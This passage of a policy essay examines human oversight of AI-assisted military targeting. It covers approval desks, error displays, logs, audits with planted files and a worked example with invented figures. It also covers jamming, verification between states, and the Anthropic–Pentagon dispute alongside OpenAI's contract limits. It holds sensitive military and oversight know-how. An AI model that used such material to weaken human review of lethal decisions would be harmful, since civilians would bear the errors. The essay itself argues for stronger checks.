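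Showing the officer how uncertain a nomination is takes almost none of her time. The screen could give the date of the newest evidence, the number of independent sources, and how often similar nominations have been wrong. Knowing that 30 of the last 200 nominations based only on phone records were mistaken is more useful to her than a score of 94%, because she can tell which files need work. But the experiments don't establish that such displays help people catch errors. Explanations made Israeli personnel less averse to the software, which is different from making them better at finding its mistakes, and the West Point cadets trusted advisers more because of a label unrelated to the advisers' accuracy. Someone also has to measure the displayed error rates, and showing a wrong figure could be worse than showing none.

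In the experiment by Skitka and her colleagues, two-person crews did no better than individuals, perhaps because both people saw the same display. A second reviewer would probably catch more of the first one's mistakes if she decided before seeing the first one's answer, or if her job was to argue against the attack. Either arrangement roughly doubles the staff.

Pressure to approve needs a different remedy. An officer isn't really free to refuse if approval takes one click and refusal takes a written explanation, or if her commander reads out the number of approved targets every evening. Both choices should take the same effort, an attack should lapse if nobody approves it in time, and a commander who overrules a refusal should have to sign for it. There is little experimental evidence on any of this. Making pilots formally accountable didn't significantly improve their performance, so just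 telling officers that they will answer for mistakes is unlikely to be enough. The drawback is that cautious officers will refuse some lawful attacks, and soldiers may be killed by a launcher that an officer spared.

### After the strike

Pakistan's delegate gave the best argument for logs at the Geneva talks. According to the United Nations transcript of the morning of 2 September, he said nobody can establish individual accountability or investigate effectively after a system has operated unless its designers have made it traceable and explainable. Earlier that morning, Russia had said it still didn't understand what these terms meant or how states would apply them.

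A useful log for an approval desk would record what was on the screen, which evidence the officer opened, how long she looked at it and what she decided. Storing the log would be cheap, but secrecy is a bigger problem because the log would record every source as well as every target. Officers may also start to work defensively, opening documents they don't read so that the log looks good.

Auditors can learn something from refusal rates, but only when the rates are low. Suppose one nomination in ten is wrong and a desk refuses one in 100. Even if every refusal is correct, the desk catches only a tenth of the mistakes. A desk that refuses 30 in 100 may be excellent or may be refusing files at random. To find out which, auditors could plant files that they know to be wrong. Airports test luggage screeners in a similar way, using software that adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images. In targeting,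 the auditors would need a very reliable way to withdraw a planted file before it led to an air strike.

The estimate that one nomination in ten is wrong has to come from investigations of past strikes, including those that nobody has complained about. The Senate bill would create a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. If near misses included wrong nominations that a reviewer stopped, the repository would also record reviewers' successes, which usually go unnoticed. This work requires staff, and the Pentagon has been losing them. According to Oliverio, the Pentagon's inspector general reported in May 2026 on the loss of civilian-harm staff.

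### What happens to one approval desk

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose four people run a desk and each has six hours a day for files after breaks, training and handovers, giving the desk 24 working hours a day. One nomination in ten is wrong. Of the wrong ones, 40% contain a visible slip and 60% name people who look just like real militants in the software's data. A reviewer refuses 5% of correct nominations and, by chance, 5% of the lookalikes. She catches about two-thirds of the slips in 20 seconds and all of them in ten minutes. New evidence exposes 80% of the lookalikes.

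| Arrangement | Work per file | Files a day | Attacks approved | Wrong attacks | Wrong share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick approval | 20 seconds | 4,320 | 3,996 | 302 | 7.6% |
| Longer review | 10 minutes | 144 | 131 | 8.2 | 6.3% |
| Longer review, then a second reader of the same file | 20 minutes | 72 | 62 | 3.9 | 6.3% |
| Longer review, plus 50 minutes gathering new evidence | 60 minutes | 24 | 21 | 0.3 | 1.4% |

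The strictest arrangement cuts the attacks the desk can approve from almost 4,000 a day to 21. Wrong attacks fall from 302 a day to 0.3, or about two a week, but mostly because there are so few attacks. If the desk had kept its 20-second reviews and stopped after 24 files a day, it would have approved only 1.7 wrong attacks a day. Better review accounts for the rest of the drop, from 1.7 to 0.3.

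The second reader doesn't help here because the first has already caught every slip. The second therefore refuses right and wrong files at the same rate, and the share of approved files that are wrong doesn't change. In practice, the first reader would miss a few slips, so the second would help a little. The same person does much more good by looking for new evidence.

The desk could spend more time on some files than others. If it spent half its hours on military vehicles in open country, at ten minutes per file, and the other half on people and buildings, at an hour per file, it could review 72 vehicle files and 12 files on people and buildings every day.

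### Are strict requirements realistic in war?

Nobody can gather new evidence, or even read a file, while a missile covers its last 3 km, so missile defence can't depend on a person reviewing each shot. The crew should decide beforehand where, when and at what kind of object the gun may fire automatically. Missiles carry no one, so shooting down a harmless one mostly wastes ammunition. But Patriot shot down crewed aircraft that its software had classified as missiles, so the exemption from human review has to be narrow. A system could fire automatically only at objects that fly in ways no crewed aircraft can, and wait for a person's decision on the rest. Some slow missiles and drones would probably get through.

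A man asleep at home poses no immediate threat, so an officer has time to check his file. He may leave before she finishes, which would be a real loss, but a much smaller one than losing a ship. Soldiers under fire also have to act quickly, but they can usually see who is shooting at them and don't need a target list.

#### Jamming

An enemy who jams the radio link can stop an operator from calling off an attack. The officer normally reads the file at a headquarters before anyone launches the weapon, so the risk of jamming doesn't justify a hurried approval. It does raise the question of what the weapon should do if it loses the link.

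If a weapon loses contact with its operator, a sensible rule would let it finish an attack on a specific object that a person has already chosen, provided only seconds remain. It might also continue a short search for radars or tanks in an area without civilians. But it should abandon any search for people, since nobody could call it off if they surrendered or a family arrived. The drawback is that an enemy with good jammers could protect its soldiers from such weapons. Jamming is hardly a problem for missile defence when the operator is on the same ship as the gun.

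#### An opponent with fewer checks

A force with quick approvals can attack far more targets than one with careful approvals. In the table, the quick desk approves about 190 times as many attacks as the strictest one, and over 90% of its approvals are right, so a commander who cared only about numbers would choose the quick desk.

For planned attacks, though, careful review wouldn't take many people. American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war. Under the strictest arrangement, approving 1,000 attacks would take about 192 working days, or two weeks for 14 people. This assumes an hour per file, which is a guess, and difficult cases would take much longer. But even if reviews took ten times as long, the 140 people needed would be few for a war on that scale, and the supply of missiles and aircraft would soon limit the number of attacks anyway.

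The objection is stronger for targets that appear during the fighting, such as a launcher that may fire in five minutes. A short check may have to be enough in these cases, and it is safer for a launcher than for a person because the launcher is visibly a weapon. An opponent's speed is a good reason to automate more in missile defence, but it isn't a legal excuse in attacks on people, because a state can't drop distinction or precautions just because its enemy has.

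#### Software that makes fewer mistakes

Some automated functions may well make fewer errors than people. On the *Vincennes*, for example, the radar data was right but the crew misread it. There seems to be no public test comparing software with a trained crew on the same real targets, so nobody outside the armed forces can say how often software makes fewer errors. If software is better at telling missiles from aircraft, it should do that job.

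In attacks on people, a force can let accurate software stop an attack without letting it start one. If a separate program checks the video for civilians and catches half of the mistakes the officer missed, wrong attacks fall by half, and a person still approves every strike. The program will also stop some right attacks, so commanders will want a way to overrule it, and they should have to leave a record when they do. Even if identification were perfect, the officer would have to judge proportionality.

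### Could another state check any of this?

An inspector can count missiles and estimate from a drone's battery or fuel tank how long it can search, but can't tell from a missile launch whether the operator reviewed the target for an hour or approved it in 20 seconds. Limits on the weapon are therefore somewhat easier to verify than the operator's review, but even those limits depend largely on software that the owner can change after the inspector leaves.

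The Geneva text offered little help. The United Kingdom saw particular value in states voluntarily sharing how they conduct legal reviews of new weapons, which it said could build international confidence in the standards they apply. Ukraine said that some parties to Additional Protocol I, which requires such reviews, have no procedures for them, while some states outside it have effective ones. If so, whether a state has joined the protocol is poor evidence of whether it reviews new weapons effectively.

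Logs might offer more if a state published a cryptographic fingerprint of its approval log every evening. The fingerprint is a short code that anyone can recompute from the log and that changes if the log does. If a strike were later investigated, the state could give inspectors that day's log, and they could check its code against the published one. A match would show that nobody had changed the log since the code was published. The original log could still be misleading, since a program could open each file for ten minutes and then click "approve". Many states would also refuse to hand over targeting files. In Geneva, Russia wanted to delete even the paragraph that required states to have internal investigation mechanisms, calling it an attempt to interfere in states' internal affairs.

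Outsiders could use the pace of attacks to set a rough upper limit on how long reviewers spent on each one. If 100 reviewers work six hours each and their side attacks 1,000 newly found targets that day, they can't have spent more than 36 minutes per attack on average. But an opponent seldom knows how many reviewers there are or how many targets they had examined in advance. For now, other states mostly have to take a promise to review attacks carefully on trust. That makes the promise a weak basis for an arms-control treaty, but it doesn't justify a state neglecting its own reviews.

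### Limits set by AI companies

A company that supplies the AI could be another outside check, because it can attach conditions to its product or withhold it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tried this with the US defence department and lost most of its government business.

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's terms for the defence department always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the company three days to agree.

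Anthropic's chief executive refused, writing in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that fully autonomous weapons may prove critical for national defence, but that today's leading AI systems aren't reliable enough to power them. On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. Hegseth then directed the department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and barred defence contractors from working with it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

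Courts have since reached different results, partly because they applied different laws. In August the California court held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court upheld the blacklisting on 25 September. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, explains that the judges split 2–1 and relied on a separate statute on supply-chain security. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed that request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*.

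Even if Anthropic had won everything, its limit wouldn't have helped the officer who approves targets. Amodei objected to weapons that "take humans out of the loop entirely", but an officer who spends 20 seconds on a target that Claude helped rank is still in the loop. The limit was also hard to enforce. The California court found that it was purely contractual, that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it, and that the company couldn't directly see how the department used the model. A monitoring tool gave prompts a risk score, but Anthropic had no access to the scores.

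OpenAI, which reached its own agreement with the department at the end of February, claims to have better protection. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), its models run only in the cloud, and it keeps control of the safety software and has cleared staff involved, so it can independently verify that nobody crosses its red lines. One of these prohibits using its technology to direct autonomous weapons. The cloud restriction should at least keep the model out of drones that have to work without a communications link. But a model in the cloud could still choose targets for a connected drone or fill an officer's list with names, and OpenAI's software can't measure how carefully the officer reads them.

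The contract is also narrower than the red line. It forbids using the system to independently direct autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy "requires human control". The Pentagon's directive calls for appropriate human judgment, not control, so a government lawyer could argue that the condition doesn't apply. OpenAI maintains that the contract holds the department to the rules as they stood at the time of the contract, even if those rules later change. Howard and Versweyveld argue in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (2026) that the published wording doesn't do this, citing Supreme Court precedent and a leading treatise on contract law. If they are right, the department could loosen OpenAI's limit by revising its own directive.

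Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors, none of which would ever hold a veto over it. He has a point about who should decide, since voters can remove a government but not a company. Suppliers could probably do more good by providing information than by forbidding uses. They know a lot about how their models fail, and they could sell targeting software only with measured error rates and a log of what each officer saw. As the California court noted, the department is free to choose its supplier, so it could still buy from a company that offered neither.
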